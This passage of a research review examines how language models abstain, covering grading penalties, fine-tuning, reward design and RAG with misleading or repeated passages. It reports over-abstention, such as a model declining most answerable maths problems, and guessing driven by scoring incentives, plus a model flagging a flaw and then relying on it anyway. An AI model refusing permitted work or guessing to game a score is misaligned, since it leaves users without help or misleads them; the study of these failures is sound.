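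Like the earlier paper, they propose that test questions state the penalty for a mistake. To see whether this would change developers' incentives, they tried a simple safeguard on four leading models from late 2025, using 4,326 factual questions. The model answers each question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Judging from the published scores, the safeguard cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from about 28% of questions to 9%, and its right answers from 71% to 61%. The safeguard lowered all four models' scores under ordinary grading, which counts only right answers, but raised them when the questions stated a penalty of 1 point per mistake.

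The safeguard also raised scores slightly when the questions stated that mistakes carried no penalty. In this case the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so the result doesn't concern abstention.

Stating the penalty wasn't enough to stop the models from guessing. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. The experiment also doesn't measure how much guessing comes from grading, because nobody trained a model under the new rules. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state how confident they want a model to be, which is one advantage of tests that don't state a penalty.

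Some newer tests report mistakes separately from accuracy. According to the website Live in the Future, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 set an accuracy record of 57% on one of them, AA-Omniscience, in April 2026, with a hallucination rate of nearly 90%. That rate presumably means that when the model didn't know the answer, it nearly always gave a wrong one instead of abstaining. It can't be a share of all questions, since the model got more than half of them right.

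### Adding "I don't know" to the training answers

The simplest way to teach a model to abstain is to fine-tune it, or train it further, on a small set of examples, some of which have "I don't know" as the target answer. Joren and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.1 8B and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. From each of two datasets, MuSiQue and HotpotQA, they took 2,000 questions with retrieved context and made three training sets. The first kept all the correct answers. The second replaced a random 20% of them with "I don't know". The third also replaced 20%, but only where a judge had labelled the context insufficient.

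The table shows the results on MuSiQue.

| Fine-tuning | Llama: right | Llama: abstained | Llama: wrong | Mistral: right | Mistral: abstained | Mistral: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 53.6% | 26.8% | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% |
| Correct answers only | 29.2% | 31.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% | 0% | 68.6% |
| "I don't know" for a random 20% | 26.8% | 37.2% | 36.0% | 23.0% | 1.2% | 75.8% |
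| "I don't know" for 20%, all with insufficient context | 25.0% | 38.8% | 36.2% | 23.0% | 2.2% | 74.8% |

After fine-tuning with "I don't know" examples, both models abstained more than the versions tuned on correct answers alone, but less than they had before any fine-tuning. The pattern was the same on HotpotQA. Across both datasets, the fine-tuned models answered wrongly at least 31% of the time. If each wrong answer cancels out a right one, the untuned version of each model scored best on each dataset.

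Choosing examples with insufficient context raised abstention by less than two points compared with choosing examples at random. One possible reason is that the third training set still contained many insufficient contexts with the correct answer as the target. If insufficient contexts were as common as in the main MuSiQue test (55.4%), about 1,100 of the 2,000 questions had one. Only 400 of those had "I don't know" as the target, so the other 700 or so would have trained the model to answer despite insufficient context.

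This kind of training can also cause far too much abstention. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, tested R-Tuning, which trains a model to answer "I don't know" to every question it fails in all of 256 attempts. After R-Tuning on factual questions, the model declined 91.3% of the school maths problems in the GSM8K dataset. It got 2.4% of the problems right, compared with 83.0% before the training. The model had apparently learned to say "I don't know" in general rather than to recognise the questions it couldn't answer.

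### Training on matched contexts

In *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) give the model contrasting examples of the same question. Suppose someone asks which room a meeting is in, and a notice says the meeting has moved. The model should answer if the notice names the new room and abstain if it doesn't, even if the model knows the old room.

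For each question $q$ with correct answer $g$, the method (RBA for short) uses three contexts:

- $C^+$ contains the passages that support the answer.
- $C^\pm$ contains the same passages plus distractors, which are related passages that conflict with the answer.
- $C^0$ contains only the distractors.

The model should give the correct answer for the first two and reply "Insufficient information" for the third. Including $C^\pm$ keeps the model from treating every disagreement between passages as a reason to abstain. Training minimises

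$$\mathcal{L} = \ell(g; q, C^+) + \alpha\,\ell(g; q, C^\pm) + \gamma\,\ell(a_0; q, C^0),$$

where $a_0$ is the abstention and $\ell(a; q, C)$ is the negative log of the probability that the model gives reply $a$ to question $q$ with context $C$. The loss is therefore high when the model gives the target reply a low probability. Li and colleagues set $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$.

Without the third term, the loss would be the same whether the model guesses or abstains when support is missing.

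They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, on 2,147 such triplets and tested it on 863 other questions from four datasets, each with and without support. Each control in the table removes or changes one part of the method. The figures are averages over the four datasets.

| Training | Right when the context has support | Answered when it has none |
|---|---|---|
| None, but with an instruction to abstain | 30.1% | 33.2% |
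| Answers only ($C^+$ and $C^\pm$) | 66.1% | 100% |
| Abstentions only ($C^0$) | 0% | 0% |
| Answers, plus abstentions on passages from unrelated questions | 65.6% | 66.6% |
| RBA | 66.1% | 0% |

The model in the fourth row was trained on as many abstentions as the RBA model, but its abstention examples used passages unrelated to the question. It learned to reject off-topic text, but it still answered two thirds of the time when the passages were related and lacked the answer. On TriviaQA, whose questions a model can often answer from memory, it answered without support 99.2% of the time. Instructing a model to abstain also failed on TriviaQA, where the rate of unsupported answers was 99.6%.

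RBA barely changed accuracy with support. The estimated change compared with training on answers only was −0.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.8 to 0.7. Llama and Mistral models gave nearly identical results. The 30.1% in the first row probably understates how often the untrained model gave the right answer, because the scoring required an exact match and a model not trained on the format may add extra words.

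The training and test contexts were built the same way, which makes a perfect score easier to reach. Li and colleagues switched from keyword search to vector search to check whether the model had merely learned the quirks of one search method. The model still answered only 0.1% of the questions without support.

The model did much worse when the context contained only part of the evidence. It answered 83.1% of the time when one supporting passage remained but the rest of the chain was missing. For example, given the passage that names the director of *Parasite* but not the one with his year of birth, it would probably still give a year. It also answered 76.5% to 99.3% of the time on artificial examples that expressed the lack of evidence in other ways, such as negation. RBA therefore teaches a model to recognise a failed search, but not to judge whether partly relevant passages are enough.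 Training on partial contexts might help, but Li and colleagues didn't try it.

### Acting on missing information

A model that writes out its reasoning can recognise that a fact is missing and then answer anyway, as the AbstentionBench results suggested. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, using maths problems with a missing premise and four sets of questions from AbstentionBench, including one on medical diagnosis. A language model judged from the reasoning whether the tested model had recognised that information was missing. The questions didn't involve retrieval, but a RAG model that reasons about its passages could fail in the same way.

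The table divides replies to questions with missing information into three groups. It assumes that a model recognised the gap whenever it abstained, which was true of all 200 abstentions that people checked.

| Method | DeepSeek 14B: missed the gap | DeepSeek 14B: noticed but answered | DeepSeek 14B: abstained | Qwen3 30B: missed the gap | Qwen3 30B: noticed but answered | Qwen3 30B: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
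| No change | 54.7% | 26.7% | 18.6% | 47.1% | 31.8% | 21.1% |
| Instruction to check for missing information | 43.5% | 3.8% | 52.7% | 27.2% | 7.0% | 65.8% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 35.3% | 12.0% | 52.7% | 30.6% | 5.8% | 63.6% |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 11.3% | 0.2% | 88.5% | 27.1% | 0.5% | 72.4% |

Before any change, both models still answered about 60% of the time after noticing that information was missing. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out replies and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, helped considerably. When information was missing, a model earned 1 point for abstaining and 0 for answering. When the question was complete, it earned 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for abstaining.

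Gu and colleagues added a rule to this in their method, Judge-Then-Solve. The model must start its reasoning with a short section that checks what information it has and judges whether the question is answerable. If not, it must stop reasoning and abstain. The model first learns this format from 1,091 examples. Reinforcement learning then gives it extra points for following the format and for acting on its own judgment. A small adjustment of up to 0.1 points discourages long reasoning that ends in an unsupported answer.

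Judge-Then-Solve almost eliminated cases where a model detected that a question lacked necessary information but still answered it. This is partly due to the format, which penalizes a model for continuing to reason after the verdict "unanswerable". Replies to questions with missing information also became much shorter, falling from about 2,600 tokens to 349 for the DeepSeek model.

It is less clear how well the method helps a model notice gaps. The DeepSeek model missed far fewer gaps after training than with the simple instruction, but Qwen3 missed about as many. Training raised Qwen3's abstention by only 6.6 points over the instruction. Gu and colleagues trained each version only once, so luck may explain some of the smaller differences.

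The models also declined some questions they could have answered. On complete questions, the share of right answers fell from 91.8% to 86.8% for the DeepSeek model and from 97.5% to 93.4% for Qwen3. For Qwen3, the instruction alone caused most of that loss, lowering the share to 94.0%.

### How the reward can cause over-abstention

The threshold rule given earlier, $(a+c)/(1+c)$, also applies to training, where $a$ is the reward for abstaining and $c$ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The table lists the cutoff for several rewards.

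| Right answer | Abstention | Wrong answer | Abstaining pays when the chance of being right is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% (never) |
| 1 | −0.5 | −1 | 25% |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 75% |
| 1 | 0 | −100 | 99% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% (always) |

The first row is ordinary grading. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) suggests the penalty of 100 for medical diagnosis, which would make a model abstain unless it was almost certain. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that adjusting the reward for abstaining directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination.

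With the reward in the last row, a model can get full marks by declining every question. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses this reward but adds a penalty for moving too far from the model's original behaviour, so the easiest way to score well is to keep the answers the model is sure of and abstain on the rest. On PopQA, accuracy among the questions the trained model attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

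Wei and colleagues used the third row's reward to train two small models and tested them with retrieval on four sets of questions. Llama 3.1 8B's right answers rose from 37.7% to 44.4% on average, and its wrong answers fell from 54.1% to 18.8%. Rewarding only right answers produced more right answers (52.2%), but nearly all the other replies were wrong.

They also varied the reward for abstaining, using CRAG, the dataset they trained on. Raising it from −0.5 to 0 cut wrong answers by 7.5 points and right ones by only 1.1. Raising it again to 0.5 cut wrong answers by 3.6 points and right ones by 6.1. Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is best, but their main score assumes that a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, 0.5 is better by their figures.

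Wei and colleagues' reward gives credit for any correct answer, whether or not the retrieved passages support it. It trains a model to abstain when it is likely to be wrong, rather than when the passages lack the answer, as RBA does. The reward therefore doesn't discourage the model from answering from memory, which is a problem if readers need to check the sources.

Even with a sensible cutoff, training can produce a model that abstains at the wrong times. In Wei and colleagues' method, a model answers the same question several times, and training favours the replies that score above the group's average. Suppose a model produces six wrong answers, each scored −1, and two abstentions, each scored 0. The average is −0.75, so training makes abstention more likely, even if the model could have learned to answer the question with more practice.

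Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *KARL* that, among the groups of replies that affect how often a model abstains, those with only wrong answers and abstentions dominate early in training. They call the result an "abstention trap". In one of their runs, Llama 3.1 8B quickly reached 100% abstention. Every reply then earned the same reward, so the model had nothing more to learn from.

*TIAR* (2026) proposes a reward for abstaining that depends on the difficulty of the question. The reward is 1 if all the model's attempts at the question fail and 0 if half succeed. This strengthens the incentive to abstain on the hardest questions, but abstaining is still worthwhile only when the model is right less than half the time.

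Gao and colleagues also make the reward depend on the whole group of replies. If at least one reply is right, abstaining scores −1, the same as a wrong answer. If none is right, abstaining scores 1. They first train on half of the questions with a reward for right answers only, then use the new reward on all of them. When they used the right-answer reward on all the questions in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining completely and never resumed, because it produced no abstentions to reward.

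This method encourages some poor guesses. If a model has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly and makes eight attempts, at least one will be right 57% of the time. In those cases, training penalises abstention on a question the model usually gets wrong.

The results on Natural Questions, without documents, show the trade-off.

| Model and reward | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
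| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed (1, 0, −1) | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fixed (1, 0, −1) | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, KARL | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% |

Gao and colleagues prefer KARL to the fixed reward because it keeps more right answers. For Llama, KARL is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good. For Qwen2.5, the limit is about 0.75 times. The fixed reward made Qwen2.5 decline 83% of the questions, including many it could have answered, but for most serious uses that version would still be better than the one trained with KARL.

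## What happens when the retrieved text is misleading, contradictory or repeated?

Most of the tests so far involve questions whose answer is missing from the retrieved text, but the text can also contain a wrong answer. Suppose someone asks when Mount Etna last erupted, and the only passage with a date gives 16 March 1997, although the original page gave 16 March 2017. The passage is on topic and supports a definite answer, so it passes both a relevance cutoff and a sufficiency check. If the model then answers "1997", that answer will also pass an answer check, because the passage supports it.

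Only information from outside the passage can expose this kind of error. That could be the model's own memory or a second source.

### One altered passage

The Etna passage comes from GRAB-RAG, a test that Yohanes Setiawan describes in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*. Setiawan took 500 questions from Natural Questions and 500 from HotpotQA, and paired the same questions with different sets of five passages:

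- *Supportive* sets contain only passages with the right answer. Most questions have just one or two of these, so the set repeats them.
- *Degraded* sets have three places for those passages and two for related passages that lack the answer.
- *Missing* sets contain five related passages that all lack the answer.
- *Misleading* sets contain one passage in which a wrong answer replaces the right one, and four related passages that lack any answer.

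A model should answer when given the first two sets and abstain when given the others. A program altered passages by swapping the answer for something of the same type, such as another person's name or a year 10 to 30 years earlier or later. In one altered passage, Jaime Jarrín takes office as President of India. The program found a clean swap for 532 of the 1,000 questions, and the comparison between missing and misleading sets uses only those.

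Setiawan tested five policies on three small open models, Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The first three policies are prompts. One tells the model to answer only from the passages, one adds that it should abstain if they don't contain enough information, and one also asks it to reason about whether they do before deciding.

The other two policies compare the passages with the model's memory. In the *memory check*, the model answers once with the passages and once without them. The system abstains if the two answers conflict and the model is at least 50% confident in its answer from memory. In the *passage check*, the system abstains if an entailment model finds any passage that contradicts the answer from memory. When the model has no confident answer from memory, neither check changes the original decision.

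The table gives averages over the three models and two datasets. The last column covers questions that a model answered correctly from supportive passages under the plain instruction to abstain, so the plain instruction scores zero there by definition.

| Policy | Answered: missing | Answered: misleading | Answered: supportive | Right answers withheld: supportive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 6% | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
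| Instruction to abstain | 0.3% | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% |
| Instruction to reason first | 0% | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
| Memory check | 0.1% | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
| Passage check | 0.2% | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

With the instruction to abstain, the models almost never answered when the evidence was missing, but they answered 41.6% of the time when it was misleading. About 63% of those answers repeated the planted error, and only 3% were right. Asking the models to reason first made little difference, which is unsurprising because the prompt asked them to reason about whether the passages were sufficient to answer the question, and the misleading passages were.

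Under this instruction, the models did much worse on Natural Questions, answering 43–74% of the misleading questions, than on HotpotQA, where they answered 14–28%. Setiawan suggests that a swap in one of HotpotQA's two-hop questions often breaks the link between the two facts needed to answer it. If so, the models abstained on HotpotQA because information seemed to be missing, and they may be no better at detecting falsehoods there than on Natural Questions.

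### Why checking against memory costs so much

The memory check cut the share of questions answered from 41.6% to 13.3% when the passages were misleading, but also from 79.3% to 33.4% when they were good. At these rates, if 100 of 1,000 questions got misleading passages and the rest got good ones, the check would stop about 28 answers based on misleading passages and withhold about 413 based on good ones. Some of those 413 would have been wrong, but the check withheld half of the right answers.

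The check withholds so many correct answers because the models got only 12.0% of the 532 questions right without passages. When a model's answer from memory disagrees with a good passage, the answer from memory is usually wrong, and the system abstains when it could have answered correctly.

For Llama on Natural Questions, the passage check withheld 30.5% of the right answers from supportive passages. When Setiawan gave the entailment model the known correct answer instead of Llama's answer from memory, that figure fell to 1.1%, and the system still answered only 6.9% of the questions with misleading passages. A live system doesn't have the correct answer, but the result suggests that the check can work well if the answer it compares with the passage is reliable. With degraded passages, however, the check still withheld 58.3% of the right answers, perhaps because the entailment model treats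 some merely related passages as contradictions.

A model's memory also can't correct a passage when both contain the same error. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how likely twelve models were to give each possible answer before seeing any evidence, then supplied evidence for one of them, such as a tool's output. Models adopted a wrong answer more readily if they had already been fairly likely to give it.

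Let $q$ be the probability of an answer before the evidence and $p$ the probability afterwards. If the evidence proposes answer $v$ and the main alternative is $y$, Kawada and Kellis's model is

$$\log\frac{p(v)}{p(y)} = w\,\log\frac{q(v)}{q(y)} + \phi,$$

where $\phi$ is the push from the evidence and $w$ is the weight on what the model believed before. Updating by Bayes' rule would give $w = 1$. On arithmetic problems, the measured weights were between 0.20 and 0.65, so the models gave too little weight to their earlier beliefs.

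With $w = 0.4$, if a model initially finds the right answer 4 times as likely as the proposed wrong one, evidence that multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by more than about 1.7 will make it more likely than the right one. If the right answer was initially 100 times as likely, the factor has to exceed about 6.3. With $w = 1$, the thresholds would be 4 and 100. A passage that repeats a common misconception is therefore especially hard to catch, because the model accepts it easily and a check against memory may confirm it.

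GRAB-RAG is limited by its small models and by its use of an automatic rule to make the misleading passages. In a sample of 200, 13% of the altered passages were obviously broken, such as one with a conflict between the Republic of Indonesia and the Samuel Adams Brewery. Excluding the broken ones raised the average answer rate on misleading questions across all five policies from 33.0% to 34.1%. The most important limit is that each set has only one false passage and nothing that contradicts it, whereas a real search often also returns a page with the right answer.

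### What models do when passages disagree

Setiawan cites an estimate that about a quarter of contexts retrieved from the web contain conflicting information. When pages disagree, a careful reader would consider who wrote each one and how they know.

Early evidence suggested that when retrieved passages contradict each other, models tended to favor the one more similar to the question. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected web pages on disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave a model one passage from each side and recorded which one its answer matched. For four of the five models, all except GPT-4, the answer more often matched the passage that was more similar to the question.

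Wan and colleagues then edited the passages. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective had no effect or made a passage less persuasive. Adding a sentence that said the text was about the question made a passage considerably more persuasive. Search engines also rank relevant pages higher, so a publisher who tailors a false page to a question could make the page easier to find and more convincing.

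The models in that study date from 2023, and they had few clues to who wrote the pages because they didn't see the addresses or dates. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested the effect of the source directly. They gave 13 open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, two tables about the same fictional person, place or thing. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and each named an invented source. Because everything was fictional, the models couldn't use memory or a real newspaper's reputation to choose between the tables.

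The models generally favoured government sources over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with higher circulation and social media accounts with more followers. So models respond to credibility when the text names a source, at least in this simple setting.

Most of the models didn't abstain when the tables conflicted. When neither table had a named source, the models had no good reason to choose either, and Schuster and colleagues offered "Can't be answered" as a third option. Qwen2.5 32B gave this option an average probability of 59.4%. The other 12 models all gave it less than 50%, and two of the OLMo 2 models gave it 0.2%.

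Newer models also respond to signs of careful work, but they can fail to check whether the work makes sense. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on workplace chats in which four sources estimate the same number. In one example, three sources put customer retention at about 82%, while the fourth, an analyst, puts it at 49% with a 95% confidence interval of 48.97–49.03%. That interval is impossibly narrow for a sample of 2,400 customers, which should give one about 4 percentage points wide.

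Pradhan and Goley measured how far a model's estimate moved from the other sources' average towards a single dissenting source's figure. If the dissenting source gave no method or statistics, the estimate barely moved. With a plausible method and valid statistics, Opus 4.5's estimate moved 68% of the way and GPT-5.4's moved 58%. When the statistics were impossible, the estimates still moved 67% and 48% of the way. Nonsensical technical jargon had little effect, so looking scientific was not enough to move the estimates much.

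When asked to review the analyst's claim by itself, every model identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. None identified a subtler flaw in a marketing claim more than 23% of the time. In the chat, however, the five models whose reasoning was visible questioned the interval in only 12–29% of cases, and often endorsed the analyst anyway. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the interval was suspicious and then gave the analyst's figure significant weight.

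Kawada and Kellis found a more extreme version of this gap on logic problems, where models that had correctly rejected a proposed answer in a separate check still adopted it 93–100% of the time when it was presented as evidence. Asking a model whether a source is reliable therefore does not guarantee that its answer will reflect that judgment.

Instructions helped somewhat. Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompts made models more sceptical of valid and impossible statistics alike, but this seems too strong for the two most prominent models. Telling Opus 4.5 to verify the statistics cut the influence of impossible ones by 24 points and of valid ones by 5. Giving GPT-5.4 a checklist of the exact tests to run cut their influence by 22 and 4 points. However, an operator would have to know which flaws to expect before writing such a checklist, and it increased the influence of impossible statistics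 on two of the smaller models.

### Supported answers that are wrong

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, tested seven models on 5,781 sets of conflicting passages. About 1,000 of these mix true evidence with misinformation. Some pair evidence from real research abstracts with false evidence that GPT-5 wrote in the same style, including references to experiments.

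The table shows how three leading models of 2025 did on the misinformation questions. The last column gives the share of claims in their responses that the passages supported.

| Model | Right answers | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.5% | 83.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.6% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.6% | 89.9% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the fewest correct answers but the best-supported claims, so a check that only measured support would have ranked it first. When passages conflict, a model can find support for either side, so a high support score is weak evidence that it picked the correct one.

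The order of the passages also matters. Yang and colleagues measured how much each passage contributed to summaries by Llama 3.1 8B. When the passages concerned different people or things with the same name, the first contributed 69.0% on average, compared with about a third if all had contributed equally. An operator can reduce the harm by shuffling the passages, which makes the bias random but doesn't remove it.

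Strong models do better when all the evidence points the same way. *LiveFact* (2026), a test of fake-news detection, paired 1,390 false claims with evidence that explicitly contradicted them. GPT-5.2 labelled 83.2% of the claims fake and only three real, and most of its errors were refusals to give a verdict. This is encouraging, but the model only had to compare a claim with evidence against it, whereas Yang and colleagues' models had to decide which evidence to believe.

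### Does repetition count as confirmation?

People tend to rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *CogBias* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 61 studies that found an effect of about half a standard deviation. A 2023 study found a similar effect in a language model, but *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) notes that the model is now obsolete and that newer ones may behave differently. More recent studies have tested repetition within the text a model answers from.

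Schuster and colleagues gave models conflicting information from a government source, which the models usually favoured, and from social media users, whom they usually didn't. They then added support for the social media version in three ways. The table shows how much each one changed the models' average preference, in percentage points of probability.

| Support for the social media version | Average change |
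|---|---|
| Two users, each with their own copy of the table | 33.9 |
| One user, with the same table shown twice | 30.0 |
| Two users, both named above a single table | 6.2 |

Repeating the table made all 13 models favour the social media version, even when the same user was the source both times. When the table appeared only once but was attributed to two users, the models still favoured the government's version. Their choice depended on how many times the text appeared, and the number of users cited as its source had little effect. They also favoured a repeated table with no source over a table that had a source but appeared once.

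Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess each source's credibility and not to let simple repetition influence them. This reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original preferences.

Training worked better. They made a copy of Gemma 3 4B and trained it to give the same answers with repeated tables as the original gave without repetition. If $f_t$ is the original model, $f_s$ the copy, $C_U$ a prompt without repetition and $C_R$ the same prompt with one table repeated, the training minimises

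$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda D\left(f_t(C_U)\,\|\,f_s(C_U)\right) + (1-\lambda)D\left(f_t(C_U)\,\|\,f_s(C_R)\right).$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of answer probabilities differ. The first term preserves the model's behaviour when nothing is repeated, and the second penalises changes in its answer when a table appears twice. Schuster and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.2, which gives the second term most of the weight.

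The training, combined with a prompt to consider credibility, reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 to 9.6 points, when a government source conflicted with an unattributed table. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. When a government source conflicted with social media, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points. The training used only newspapers and private individuals as sources, so what the model learned also applied to new types of source.

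This result is promising, but it comes from one small model that chose between two tables without writing out any reasoning. After training, the model also treated two users with a table each more like two users named above a single table. It had therefore become less sensitive to repeated text in general, including text from a second source that might be independent, which is a drawback for anyone who wants a model to respond to corroboration.

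### Paraphrases

A program can easily find and remove exact copies, but rewritten copies are harder to find. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) tested whether rewritten copies have a similar effect. Its dataset, GroupQA, has 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, with an average of nine web passages each.

For about 200 of the questions, Naphade first recorded a model's answer without documents, then gave the model up to ten documents supporting the opposite answer. These were either different documents or paraphrases of a single one.

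| Model | Changed its answer: different documents | Changed its answer: paraphrases of one document |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

Paraphrases changed the answer more often for every model. With only 200 questions, gaps of 6 or 7 points could be due to chance. But even equal rates would be a problem, because ten rewordings of one document contain no more evidence than the original.

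With one or two documents, different documents changed Llama's answer more often than paraphrases of the same document did, but as the number of documents grew, paraphrases changed it more often. The questions have no agreed answers, so a changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake.

When the context already contained a document from each side, the models changed their answers less often, and additional paraphrases soon stopped making much difference. Different documents influenced Llama 3.1 70B more than paraphrases did, although the smaller models still responded more to paraphrases in some cases. Naphade suggests searching for opposing views as well as removing duplicates. A system that searches only for confirmation of its first answer would create the one-sided context in which repetition did the most harm.

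### When repetition has little effect

Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*. They used 1,900 questions about fictional events so that models couldn't answer from memory. Every document supported the right answer. A model received one document, five copies of it, five paraphrases of it, or five documents of different types: a news story, a blog post, an encyclopedia article, a corporate document and a social media post.

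| Model | One document | Five copies | Five paraphrases | Five different documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 53.2% | 52.5% | 56.7% | 77.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 69.6% | 66.3% | 67.3% | 86.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6% | 72.1% | 71.6% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 68.9% | 68.2% | 67.7% | 80.1% |

Copies and paraphrases made little difference. Five different documents produced 17–47% more right answers than five copies, a gain of 12 to 25 percentage points.

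Some types of document were much easier for the models to use, which is a simpler explanation for this result than models giving weight to independent confirmation. With a single encyclopedia article, Llama 3.1 8B answered 84.6% of questions correctly, compared with 61.9% for a single social media post. Every set of five different documents included an encyclopedia article, and Llama's score with all five was 87.8%, only slightly higher than with the encyclopedia article alone. Gemma 3 12B did better with one encyclopedia article (82.4%) than with the full set (80.1%). These comparisons are rough because the single-document scores come from a somewhat different group of questions.

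Ross and colleagues attribute the gain to diversity itself. They repeated the test with Llama 3.1 8B on 252 questions for which no document contained the answer in its exact or nearly exact words. Accuracy still rose, from 41.7% with one document to 64.7% with five different ones. The extra documents therefore can't have helped only by containing the answer word for word. They could still have helped by explaining the fact more clearly, in which case one good document might do as well as five.

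### Reconciling the results

These studies measure different things. Ross and colleagues' test had only one answer to find. A model failed when it couldn't extract that answer from the document, and another copy of the document wouldn't help. In the other two studies, the model had to choose between competing answers, and repetition could change its choice although it added no evidence.

Repetition may have had a large effect in Schuster and colleagues' test but a weaker one in GroupQA's contexts with both sides because the models had different amounts of competing evidence. Schuster and colleagues' tables were equally plausible and differed in a single detail, so a model had little except the source to go on, and even a small influence could decide its answer. GroupQA's passages contain real arguments, which gave the model other reasons to prefer one side. The measurements also differ, since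 Schuster and colleagues recorded shifts in probability and Naphade counted changed answers.

Duplicates mostly waste space when every retrieved page agrees and is right, but they can determine the answer when a false claim appears on many pages and the correction on only one. Real systems face both situations, and the operator usually doesn't know in advance which one a question will produce. None of the three studies tested repetition on the strongest current models, which may be less affected by it.

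This makes a model's final answer a poor guide to how many sources support it. A confident answer given after reading ten passages together could rest on ten independent reports or on one report and nine rewrites. Asking the model to explain its answer isn't a reliable way to tell. Naphade asked Llama 3.1 70B which document's removal would change its answer most, and compared the reply with the effect of actually removing each document. The model was right on only 26% of questions, compared with about 11% for picking one of nine documents at random.

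Models in the same study were better at narrower tasks. They recognised conflicts between documents about 90% of the time or more, and usually identified which side each document was on. A system can therefore, for example, have the model answer from each passage in isolation and use ordinary code to count how many answers agree. That stops repeated passages from influencing how the model reads the others, but the copies still inflate the count unless the system also traces them to their common origin.

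## How does a minimum source count work, and what does it cost?

A system that has a separate answer from each passage can count how many passages support each answer and withhold any answer that too few passages support. How much protection this gives depends on what the system counts.

### What the rule counts

Suppose someone asks when Bong Joon-ho was born, and the search returns five passages. Two come from the same encyclopedia article and give the year as 1969. A third, from a film festival's website, also gives 1969. The other two are reviews of *Parasite* that don't mention his birth. Three passages support the answer, but they come from only two publishers. A system that requires at least three sources would answer if it counts supporting passages, but abstain if it counts publishers.

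The number of retrieved passages doesn't show whether they support an answer. The blog post *Sufficiency Gating* describes a minimum-count rule that scores each retrieved item by its similarity to the question. The system answers if the best score is at least 0.4, if the best score is at least 0.35 and two items are relevant, or if the average is at least 0.3 and three items are relevant. If the question asks for a birth year, three reviews of *Parasite* might meet the last condition without giving one, and three passages that each give a different year might also meet it. The rule checks only relevance and quantity, and the post doesn't report how often it lets errors through.

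The simplest way to count the passages that support an answer is to look for the answer's wording in each one. Weller, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Against Disinformation Attacks in Open-Domain Question Answering*, treat an answer as reliable if it appears in more than five of 100 retrieved passages. If the answer to an unrelated question is 1969, this test can count a passage that mentions 1969 only as the year of the first moon landing. It also counts every passage from a long article separately, so one article that repeats an error could reach the minimum by itself.

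A system can also count citations, but it has to count them separately for each claim. A paragraph with three claims and three citations may look well supported even though each claim has only one source. The system also has to check that each cited source supports its claim.

Counting distinct publishers comes closest to what people usually mean by a second source. The system has to record where each passage came from and recognise when several websites belong to one organisation. Even then, two publishers may have copied the same report.

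### Why agreement is evidence

If two sources make mistakes independently, they will rarely make the same one. Suppose each source is right with probability $p$, and its errors are spread evenly over $m$ possible wrong answers. If $k$ sources all give the same answer, the probability that it is right is

$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + m\left(\frac{1-p}{m}\right)^k}.$$

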